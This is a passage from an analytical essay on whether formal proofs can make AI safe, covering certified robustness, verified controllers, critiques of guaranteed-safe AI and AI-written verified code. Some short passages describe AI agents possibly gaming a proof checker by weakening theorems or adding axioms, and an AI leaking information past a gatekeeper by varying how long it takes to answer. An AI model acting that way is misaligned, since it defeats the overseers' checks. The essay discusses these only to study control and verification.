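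Since then, deterministic certificates have reached ImageNet and networks with 2 billion parameters, but each still proves only that a label stays the same near one image. Christiano was concerned with failures on any input a system might meet. Proofs about controllers have come closer to addressing that concern, because they cover every state in a region.

### Whether provability must cost accuracy

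Mangal and colleagues, several of whom develop Lipschitz networks, argue that accuracy, robustness and provability do not conflict in theory. An unavoidable conflict would limit what better design could achieve.

Mangal and colleagues assume that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on all of them. An earlier proof of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness used data with overlapping classes, where identical inputs could have different correct labels. They consider such data a poor model of any task where robustness makes sense, and they cite evidence that the classes in standard image datasets are separated.

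For provability, they rely on a 2023 result by Klas Leino, one of the co-authors. On separated data, there is always a function whose robustness a simple Lipschitz check can establish at every data point. One way to build such a function is to give each class *c* a score that falls with distance from the images in that class:

$$s_c(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \varepsilon - \text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image in class } c\bigr)$$

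On an image of a cat, the "cat" score is ε and all other scores are zero, because the other classes are at least 2ε away. The gap between the two highest scores is therefore ε, and changing the image by some distance shrinks the gap by at most that distance. The check therefore certifies a radius of ε, which is all the task requires.

But writing this function down requires knowing every image in each class, which is what the network was supposed to learn. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the function may be hard to learn, and that approximating it with a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is robust but hard to certify. The theorem removes an objection in principle, but it does not predict how accurate a certified network will be in practice.

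Mangal and colleagues also show what certified accuracy implies for new inputs. If the classes are separated and the correct label never changes within a ball, the certified accuracy over all inputs of the same kind is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the radius. A test set only estimates that figure, but a standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. For the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the margin at 95% confidence is

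$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% would imply an accuracy of at least about 80.5% on new images under every attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This assumes that the new images come from the same source as the test set and that the designers did not tune the network to the test set. Empirical robust accuracy does not give a lower bound on accuracy under untested attacks.

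The defence applies mainly to networks trained for certification. Mangal and colleagues regard verifying finished networks as an interesting research problem with limited practical use. In one competition, leading tools needed up to five minutes per case to settle 80% of cases for a small residual network. Even if their defence succeeds, it offers little support for proofs about networks already trained without verification in mind.

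They also argue that robustness can make whole systems safer. In studies of vision-based systems, more accurate perception led to stronger formal guarantees for the system, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. Together, these observations make the claim plausible, but neither shows that a larger certified radius made any system safer.

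### Proofs about controllers

In an early example, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify neural networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Their proof about distant, much slower aircraft covers every input of that kind, not just those near a test case. But it concerns only one network's output at one moment. A proof that two aircraft never collide would also need a model of how they move after each piece of advice.

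Closed-loop verification includes such a model. The network reads the state of a system and issues a command, equations give the next state, and the cycle repeats. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition in which five tools worked on 12 problems involving such systems. The results differed on two problems, a single pendulum and one in controlling orientation, because one tool represented them differently from the others, and sound tools can disagree when they prove things about different models.

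The properties are easier to see in Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They trained small networks to control simulated systems and proved that each system settles at its target from every starting state in a given region, called a region of attraction. The proof uses a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For every state *x* in a box *B*, with next state *x*⁺, the verifier checks that

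$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \bigl[\,V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \;\text{ and }\; x^+ \in B\,\bigr]$$

where ρ is a cut-off and κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. States with *V* at or above the cut-off get no guarantee. From any other state in the box, *V* falls by at least the fraction κ and the system stays in the box. The next state is therefore also below the cut-off, so the same argument applies again, and *V* shrinks towards zero.

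| System | Controller's information | Variables in the proof | Units in each controller layer | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 8, 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

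In the last two rows, a second network with two layers of 8 units estimates the full state from the sensor readings, and the proof covers both networks together. These are guarantees about a whole system, with the equations of motion as the world model and settling at the target as the specification. They are also narrow, since the proofs for the systems with sensors treat only the starting conditions as uncertain and do not allow for wind or sensor noise.

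Part of the progress came from changing the condition that the verifier checks. Earlier methods required *V* to fall everywhere in the box, but certified only the largest region below a single value of *V* that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system on a square that moves 10% closer to the centre at every step, where *V* is the squared distance from the centre. The earlier approach certifies only the largest circle inside the square, 79% of its area, while the new condition certifies the whole square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only about 8% of the box.

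The number of variables has also grown. According to Yang and colleagues, two comparable methods from 2019 and 2022 handled two-dimensional systems, and one from 2023 handled four-dimensional systems. Their own method, from 2024, handled eight dimensions.

Better training has also enlarged the certified regions. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first trained networks on states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, expanding the training area to follow simulated paths that reached the target. They then searched for violations and trained the networks to remove them. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume grows quickly with dimension, so the larger figure reflects a much smaller increase in width. In six dimensions, a region seven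 times as wide in every direction has almost 120,000 times the volume. On the systems they could verify, their verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver.

These projects used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competitions on image networks and other benchmarks. In a tutorial from May 2026, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to several properties besides settling at a target. It can compute a box that must contain the system's next state, or prove that different paths converge. It can also prove that a system never leaves a safe set. For this, an engineer supplies a function *h* that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the verifier checks that

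$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

throughout the safe set, for some positive constant α. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly *h* is allowed to fall, so the system cannot cross it.

The tutorial's examples are small. One computes bounds for a one-dimensional system whose network has two hidden layers of 16 units, and another verifies a two-dimensional oscillator. But the tutorial also supports the claim that design matters. For controlling a quadrotor in a vertical plane, a network trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained only on violations.

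### Valid proofs and faulty programs

A proof outlasts new attacks only if it is valid and covers the intended inputs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable faults in the GloRo certifier mentioned earlier. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding in floating-point arithmetic. One of the programming errors could make the certifier calculate the wrong Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. An attacker who chose a network's starting weights could therefore make the network appear robust when it was not, even if the victim later trained it for robustness.

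Yang and colleagues found a different kind of error in the code for an earlier controller proof. The system had six variables, each between −1 and 1. The proof was meant to leave out only a small box around the target, where every variable was within 0.1 of zero. By mistake, the code left out all states in which any variable was that close to zero. The share of the volume it actually checked was

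$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

instead of more than 99.99%. After the developers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get it to train a controller successfully for that system.

Errors like these are consistent with an engineering problem, since people can find and fix them. The 2025 work on the faulty certifier also produced a replacement with a formal proof that rules out all three faults. But a certificate from an unverified program could still fail even if no one invents a better attack.

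### Objections from security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, even when the mathematics is right. Their main objection is that an adversarial example can itself be certified, so a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with an input. Mangal and colleagues seem to prove the opposite, that an input that passes a certification check during use is not an adversarial example.

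The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose a classifier labels positive numbers "cat" and negative numbers "dog", and certifies an input if no change of up to 1 can alter its label. The original input is 1.5, a cat. An attacker who can change it by at most 1 can move it to 0.5, which the classifier still labels "cat" but does not certify. An attacker who can change it by up to 3 can move it to −1.5, which the classifier labels "dog" and certifies.

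Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot exceed the certified radius, and Cullen and colleagues accept that such an attacker cannot change the label. Cullen and colleagues' objection therefore applies only to attackers who can exceed the radius. That is still a serious limitation for image classifiers, because certified radii are so small that an attacker can often exceed them without making a visible change. The classifier's original label may also be wrong.

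The attacker limited to a change of 1 still made the altered input fail the check. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit such failures to make a system less useful. A vehicle that stops whenever a check fails might never hit anyone, but an attacker could keep it from moving.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who knows the certified radius can skip the certified ball and search only outside it. The guarantee inside the ball still holds, but this is a good reason to restrict access to the certificates.

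Another gap is that an attacker might use a different norm from the certified one, or rotate the image, which can change many pixel values at once. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in an ℓp norm is a minimum requirement and that the methods extend to other changes. A certifier can, for example, treat the angle of rotation as the input and bound it. They doubt that anyone can formally define similarity between images in general. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, since an attacker could fool both networks. Certifiers can therefore add further properties one at a time, but this does not protect against an attacker who can choose a change that nobody has specified.

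Cullen and colleagues also object that researchers test certificates on a few standard datasets and report radii without context. On one dataset, a radius of 2 around an image might contain every other image, and on another it might contain none. The separation condition provides some of the missing context, because it compares the radius with the distance between classes. But someone would have to measure that distance for each new application.

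The objection that most research concerns classifiers is weaker now that the same verifier also handles controllers. The lack of software ready for practical use is still a problem, as faults in published code confirm. Cullen and colleagues recommend following the example of OpenDP, a shared privacy library whose developers check both code and proofs. Mangal and colleagues also concede that certified defences are not widely used.

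Finally, Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, a result they call security theatre. The concern is reasonable, but they present no measurements of how users of certified systems behave. They are also objecting to how people describe certificates, not to the possibility of proving useful properties.

### How far the premises reach

Most of the remaining objections concern what a proved property leaves out. The same logic of proof applies to large and small systems, but the evidence that people can prove useful properties is much more limited.

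The number of variables is one obstacle to verifying controllers. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how α,β-CROWN splits the box of possible states into smaller boxes until its bounds are tight enough. Dividing each variable's range into ten would produce a million boxes for six variables and 100 million for eight. A quadrotor moving freely in three dimensions has 12 variables for its position, orientation and rates of change, so it would need a trillion. The verifier needs fewer boxes because it splits only where necessary, and it can process tens of thousands at once, but the number of boxes still tends to grow quickly with the number of variables.

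Splitting the input this way is infeasible for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, and splitting ReLUs instead is too slow for large networks. Lipschitz networks avoid the search, but the property proved for them is much weaker than those proved for the controllers.

The successes therefore come from two different settings. The controllers have strong guarantees about a whole system, but their networks have a few dozen units and the proofs involve at most eight variables. The image classifiers have up to 2 billion parameters and more than 100,000 inputs, but their guarantees cover only one label in a small ball around an input. None of these examples combines a large network, many inputs and a guarantee about a whole system. Treating the remaining work as engineering assumes that this combination is possible.

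Mangal and colleagues hope that transformers with a finite Lipschitz constant could one day support some security guarantees for large language models, but they do not name a property to prove. Leino's theorem does not settle whether such guarantees are possible, because it applies to classifiers whose classes are separated. A controller that steers by camera would be a more immediate test, and Yang and colleagues name images as a possible next step beyond the six lidar distances their controller takes as input. The proof would have to cover a larger network with many more inputs, and it would need a model of how every scene in the specification appears to the camera.

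## The case for reading the record as a warning

The same record can also support a pessimistic conclusion. Norm-ball robustness looks like one of the easiest things to prove about a neural network, because its specification is short and exact and needs no world model. Yet after about eight years of work, the best deterministic certificates cover only 41.2% of ImageNet test images against perturbations too small to see, while an ordinary classifier gets 88.6% right. Safety properties are harder to write down, and they depend on how the world responds to the AI's actions. If researchers can still prove this little in the easier case, they should expect to prove even less about safety.

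Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have made parts of this argument, but none has made all of it, so this version is a reconstruction. It depends most on whether norm-ball robustness is the easier case.

### Whether an easy specification makes an easy proof

A short statement can be extremely hard to prove. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. No one has proved it or found a counterexample.

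A longer specification can still be easy to prove. The proof that a pendulum settles at its target has to include the equations of motion, but the verifier finished it in 33 seconds because there were only two variables and the controller had a few dozen units. An ImageNet certificate has to allow for changes in 150,528 values at once, in a network large enough to tell 1,000 classes apart. Norm-ball robustness is therefore hard to prove on large images, even though it is easy to state.

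One part of the argument holds despite this objection. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate simple linear conditions is NP-complete, so a verifier that accepts both those conditions and more complicated ones has a worst case at least as hard. But this result applies to whole classes of problems, and a particular safety property may still be easier to prove than robustness around a particular photograph.

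Some causes of lost accuracy are also more likely than others to affect other kinds of safety proof. Smoothing's trouble with large images comes from the shape of the ℓ∞ ball, which has no obvious counterpart in a proof about a power grid. Loose bounds are a more general problem. They can arise whenever a verifier must bound a network's behavior across a region of inputs, as it must for neural certificates for controllers. Restricted layers are likely to reduce accuracy in any design that relies on a small Lipschitz constant, whatever property is being proved. The warning is therefore strongest for proofs that depend on analyzing a large trained network with many inputs.

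"Eight years of work" may also overstate the effort, since certified training has used far less computing power than adversarial training. More investment would probably help, but LipNeXt improved only modestly with size, which suggests that larger models alone would close the gap slowly.

### Networks with billions of parameters

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the weights of AI models are completely intractable to reason about. He maintained Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users, and he likes formal verification as one method among several. But he thinks even a very small model, by which he means one with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

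LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, is an apparent counterexample. None of its layers can magnify a change to its input, so the certifier doesn't have to examine how the parameters interact, and this limit still holds when layers are added or widened. Hu and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz-based certification can benefit from the same scaling trends as the rest of machine learning. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't prevent certification when the architecture supplies the bound.

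However, Hatfield-Dodds refers to what tools can *usefully* verify, and LipNeXt's design guarantees only that the logits change slowly. This implies that a label is stable near a given image, but not that the network never labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Certificates for individual images can't simply be added up to prove such a claim either, because covering the space of 224 × 224 colour images would take more than 10^400,000 ℓ2 balls of radius 36/255. Most of that space is noise, but nobody has mathematically defined the part that contains realistic photographs.

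The evidence favours Hatfield-Dodds on networks that were not designed for verification. The largest network in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests had about 24 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size he calls very small. Two advocates of provable safety largely agree with him. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that the weights of large models are intractable and says that the framework instead seeks guarantees about a formal world model, which might contain small neural networks. Omohundro writes in a comment on Ammann's reply that bounding the behaviour of transformers is unlikely to be practical.

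Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. But the formally verified replacement for the GloRo certifier rules out the original's rounding fault, so a proof can account for rounding.

### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann quotes at length, is mainly about the world outside the network. Dickson argues that any proof about a physical system is a proof about a simplified and uncertain description of it. Making that description accurate would require detailed data about the system's initial state. When the Perseverance lander went to Mars, for example, engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land safely or that a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Dickson therefore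 expects no provably safe DNA synthesizers, no strong guarantees that drones will never harm people, and no proofs that a chatbot will never misinform.

The robustness record supports almost none of Dickson's argument, because a norm-ball certificate involves no physical model and no initial state. Dickson could be right or wrong regardless of how easy networks are to certify. The record is relevant in one way, because the norm ball is itself a simplified description of what attackers can do, and Dickson warns about valid proofs based on inadequate descriptions.

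Ammann replies that a world model does not have to be exact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and possibly more. For example, a model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the initial state, since it can include every state consistent with the data.

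In an example from biology, Ammann suggests proving that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This could be much simpler than simulating the whole human body, because each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. The method would err on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

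Omohundro proposes an even simpler specification for DNA synthesizers. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving DNA safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never proposed such a proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine cannot make any others. This needs no model of the human body, but the protection is only as good as the board's list.

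Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and a rough estimate, since the framework's verifier levels include guarantees between the two, such as a proof that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

The robustness record does bear on the idea of sound overapproximation, because bound propagation works in the same way and fails when its bounds are too loose. A cautious world model can have the same problem. Suppose that it lets a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. After *t* seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

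$$\pi (2t)^2 \text{ square metres,}$$

which is about 13 square metres after one second and about 1,260 after ten. A car that had to keep out of the larger circle could hardly use the street. Certified training reduced this problem for networks by changing them until the bounds were tight. Engineers can do something similar with a machine or a railway, but they can't retrain pedestrians.

Another way to keep the bounds tight is to shorten the time horizon. Dickson sees short horizons as a weakness of such guarantees. Ammann answers that the black-box Simplex design needs only short horizons, though it also needs a safe state to return to.

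They also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will speed up proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications before the most dangerous systems arrive. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model and find cases the model handles badly, while people check the result. She cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, but that benchmark tests theorem proving, where Dickson already expects progress. Her main example for modelling is a single system, WorldCoder.

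In a comment on Ammann's reply, a critic who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The same critic complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent need to control advanced AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's own account lends some support to this complaint. She considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for safety to be formally specified.

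The critic also calls the agenda vaporware and asks for a demonstration. A supporter replied that the framework paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects to test the idea. That defence is weaker now, because ARIA has dropped its planned second phase of physical applications and few results are finished. The critic further argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a deployed system. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong.

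Another commenter asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Part of Ammann's answer is to limit what the AI can communicate by requiring it to prove that its solution is the only correct one. Its only choice would then be whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A further comment turns this into a limit on how many times people may use the system, but notes that the AI could pass on more information by varying how long it takes to answer. Requiring a unique solution would also exclude any task with several good solutions, including most writing and design.

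### What Gödel's theorem guarantees

Omohundro argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. Advocates sometimes support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. If a statement φ is true in every possible structure that satisfies a set of axioms Γ, then a finite proof of φ from Γ exists:

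$$\Gamma \models \varphi \;\Longrightarrow\; \Gamma \vdash \varphi$$

If safety follows from the axioms that describe a system and its surroundings, there is a proof of it. But a system may be safe only because of some fact the axioms leave out. Then other structures satisfy the same axioms and are unsafe, so no proof of safety from those axioms exists.

The theorem also sets no limit on the length of the proof or the computation needed to find it. If a network is robust around a photograph, running it on every 8-bit image in the ball proves this, but at a radius of 36/255 that proof would have more than 10^3,000 cases. Whenever a certifier rejects a photograph around which the network is robust, a proof exists that the certifier did not find.

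Verifiers often fail to certify images on which a network is in fact robust. On one of Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks, the best relaxation of its kind missed at least 27% of the images in this way. The lack of a known proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

Researchers also cannot count on a short proof existing. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is *not* robust, since anyone can check it by running the network once. If every true property in the class that Katz and colleagues studied also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Some true properties of ReLU networks therefore probably have only very long proofs, whatever the proof method. For axioms rich enough to describe computer programs in general, no computable formula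 can give an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by searching every proof up to the limit, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Omohundro wants engineers to design systems whose safety they can prove, so he does not need a short proof for every safe system. But Gödel's theorem doesn't show whether people can build such systems, or how capable they would be. Evidence on both questions has to come from actual designs, including the certified networks.

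### Whether other properties are easier to prove

If the loss of accuracy were peculiar to norm balls, proofs of other properties might do better. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were 99.92% accurate on average.

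There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This does not scale, because a fifth number would multiply the inputs by 64. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned. They found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers that receive the most attention, so its output is usually the largest number.

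One proof tests only simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. The researchers proved that if the network is right on all the simple sequences related to a more varied one, it is right on that one too. Even shorter proofs test only some of the simple sequences, by grouping sufficiently small numbers and using worst-case values for them. A proof has to set anything it leaves unexplained to the most harmful possible value.

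| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Tests simple sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Treats small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for repeated variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

Testing only the simple sequences takes about 4 million times fewer operations than testing every input, and lowers the certified accuracy by less than 5 points. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers it by a further 25 points. The correction in the last row addresses the same error that interval arithmetic makes with *x* − *x*. Other variants of the proof certified an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

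The researchers identify a problem they call compounding structureless errors. When they replaced several of the network's matrices with simpler ones, each replacement caused only a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel out. Robustness proofs have a similar problem when a certifier multiplies the Lipschitz constants of ordinary layers.

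This is some of the best evidence for the warning, because the same difficulty appears with a different property and without a norm ball. It comes from one-layer networks, though, and errors can build up more in deeper ones. On the other hand, nobody trained these networks to be easy to verify. Certified training greatly tightened the bounds for robustness, and something similar might work here.

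Among proofs of similar length, those that described a network's mechanism more faithfully also tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks, and notes that a bound is generally useless without an explanation of the mechanism.

### Explanations instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to account for every way parts of a network could interact, even when the interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. For example, one unit in an image network may detect curves by using the output of an earlier curve detector. Proving that it works would require proving that no other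 unit cancels the earlier detector's signal. Researchers normally assume no such unit exists unless they find one.

ARC wants to make this kind of assumption mathematically precise. To build a heuristic explanation, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but a tenth is the natural estimate if no pattern is known. In 2018, Christiano counted verification among the promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures. But in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) expected formal proof to be impossible for some complex questions in machine learning.

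ARC compares explanations by how much they leave to coincidence. It measures this in bits, adding the information needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that returns "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
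|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 | about 107 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation amounts to a proof, because either a statement or its negation is always true. Noticing the OR gate doesn't prove the result, but it makes it much less surprising. ARC reports that, for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

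However, the estimate comes without a guarantee. An attacker could exploit a pattern that nobody has noticed, and training could produce such a pattern by accident. A heuristic explanation therefore lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is that a proof holds against attacks nobody has thought of.

An explanation of this kind may not be much easier to find than a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use it. In *Returning to ARC*, published in 2026, ARC's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan relies on the hope that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which the director considers less likely than not. ARC's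 move away from proof is therefore evidence that proof looks hard, but not that ARC has found an easy alternative.

### The price in accuracy

Even a fast and valid proof is of little use if developers don't want the network it applies to. The LipNeXt network with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 mislabels 43% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary classifier mentioned earlier. Few companies would accept nearly four times as many errors for protection against invisible changes, unless a customer, insurer or regulator required it. The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. Two datasets are too few to establish a trend, but they give reason to worry that the loss grows with the difficulty of the task.

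It is unclear how much accuracy developers would give up for a certificate. Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences are not widely used. An unacceptable loss of accuracy could explain this, but so could a lack of practical software or the certificates' narrow coverage.

Hatfield-Dodds has a related concern about proposals to use verified software instead of generally capable AI. He supports such software wherever it works better, but doubts it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also expects people would soon turn a powerful tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. People have a reason to get around any restriction that makes a system less useful, whether the restriction limits the system's accuracy or its freedom to act.

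Ammann argues that guaranteed-safe AI would get cheaper over time because developers could reuse a world model and a safety specification for one AI system after another, which would reduce their incentive to avoid safety measures. But reuse only saves developers the work of writing new models and specifications. If a guarantee also requires a network that is easy to verify, developers give up some accuracy each time they train a new one.

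## The case that the record has little bearing on these proposals

The optimistic and pessimistic readings both assume that making AI safe by proof means proving things about large trained networks. Many of the proposals don't require such proofs. A verifier can check the action, program or plan that a network proposes without analysing the network. If that is enough, the ImageNet figures measure progress on a problem those proposals don't have to solve. Verified software and the programs and proofs that AI systems now write would be better precedents.

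### Checking the answer instead of the network

Ammann comes closest to making this argument in her reply to critics, where she says that the guarantees concern a formal world model, not the weights of a large AI model. In a comment on that reply, Omohundro describes how solutions would be checked. A language model may use any computation to find a solution, but it must supply a proof with it. A gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little compute, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

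Suppose a network outputs 89 × 97 as a factorization of 8,633. One multiplication confirms the answer, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. If an attacker makes the network output 87 × 99 instead, the same check gives 8,613, which doesn't match. Adversarial examples can waste time, but they can't make the check accept a wrong answer.

How much this helps depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They suggest that an interpretable world model may likewise be easier to build than an interpretable policy, though they call this an empirical question. Given the rules, a verifier can quickly check whether a move is legal. To prove that the move doesn't lose the game, it would have to search through replies and counter-replies, which is infeasible in most positions. Checking a plan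 for a physical system can be hard for the same reason, because the verifier has to consider everything the world model allows.

The argument also applies only to tasks whose answers someone can specify and check. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks what fraction of economically valuable work that would be, and no one gives an estimate.

### Verified software

The best-known examples are programs that people verified by hand. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. Specialists also spent several years proving that CompCert, a C compiler, generates assembly code that behaves as the C program does. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

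Neither proof covers everything the software depends on. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, so it doesn't cover the separate programs that turn this code into an executable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

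Within those limits, the proofs are much stronger than a norm-ball certificate. They cover every input the specification allows, not just those near a test case, and verifying a program doesn't make it less accurate. If a proof fails, the developers can rewrite the code. Ammann cites seL4 and a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, as evidence that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. That holds only for bugs that violate the specification, but nobody can claim anything similar for a large image classifier.

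### Programs and proofs that AI writes

Verified software has been rare because it takes so much human labour, and AI may change that. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models given formal specifications could write a program and a proof that it meets them. A proof checker then accepted or rejected each result. The success rates that ARIA cites from this benchmark count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and single models did worse.

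| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus pass routine proof steps to automatic solvers, while Lean needs a more explicit proof. Verus proofs must also account for the limits of machine arithmetic, such as numbers too large for their allotted memory. Each model had only five attempts per task, or ten for one especially hard set. The tasks were small, with solutions typically under 100 lines.

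Progress since then has been fast. The benchmark included VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks, and in 2025 at least one model solved 25.4% of them in Lean. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that their system EasyProver had resolved all 189. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier models also had to write the programs, whereas EasyProver received fixed statements about existing programs and could resolve a statement by proving it false.

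EasyProver is a small-scale example of Omohundro's arrangement. It runs an ordinary commercial language model as a team of agents, which try different approaches and delegate parts of the proof to one another. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents, and nobody needs to trust any of them. An agent might weaken the theorem, leave a gap or add an axiom to get its proof accepted, so the system fixes the theorem in advance and a separate program rejects any proof with gaps or unapproved axioms. Users still have to trust the theorem statement, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step.

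The same system proved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen informal solutions during training. If it had, the score would overstate the model's ability, but the proofs would be just as valid. The validity of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose isn't assured until someone formalises it or checks it by hand.

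Costs have fallen too. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. It leaves open how well this will work for customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

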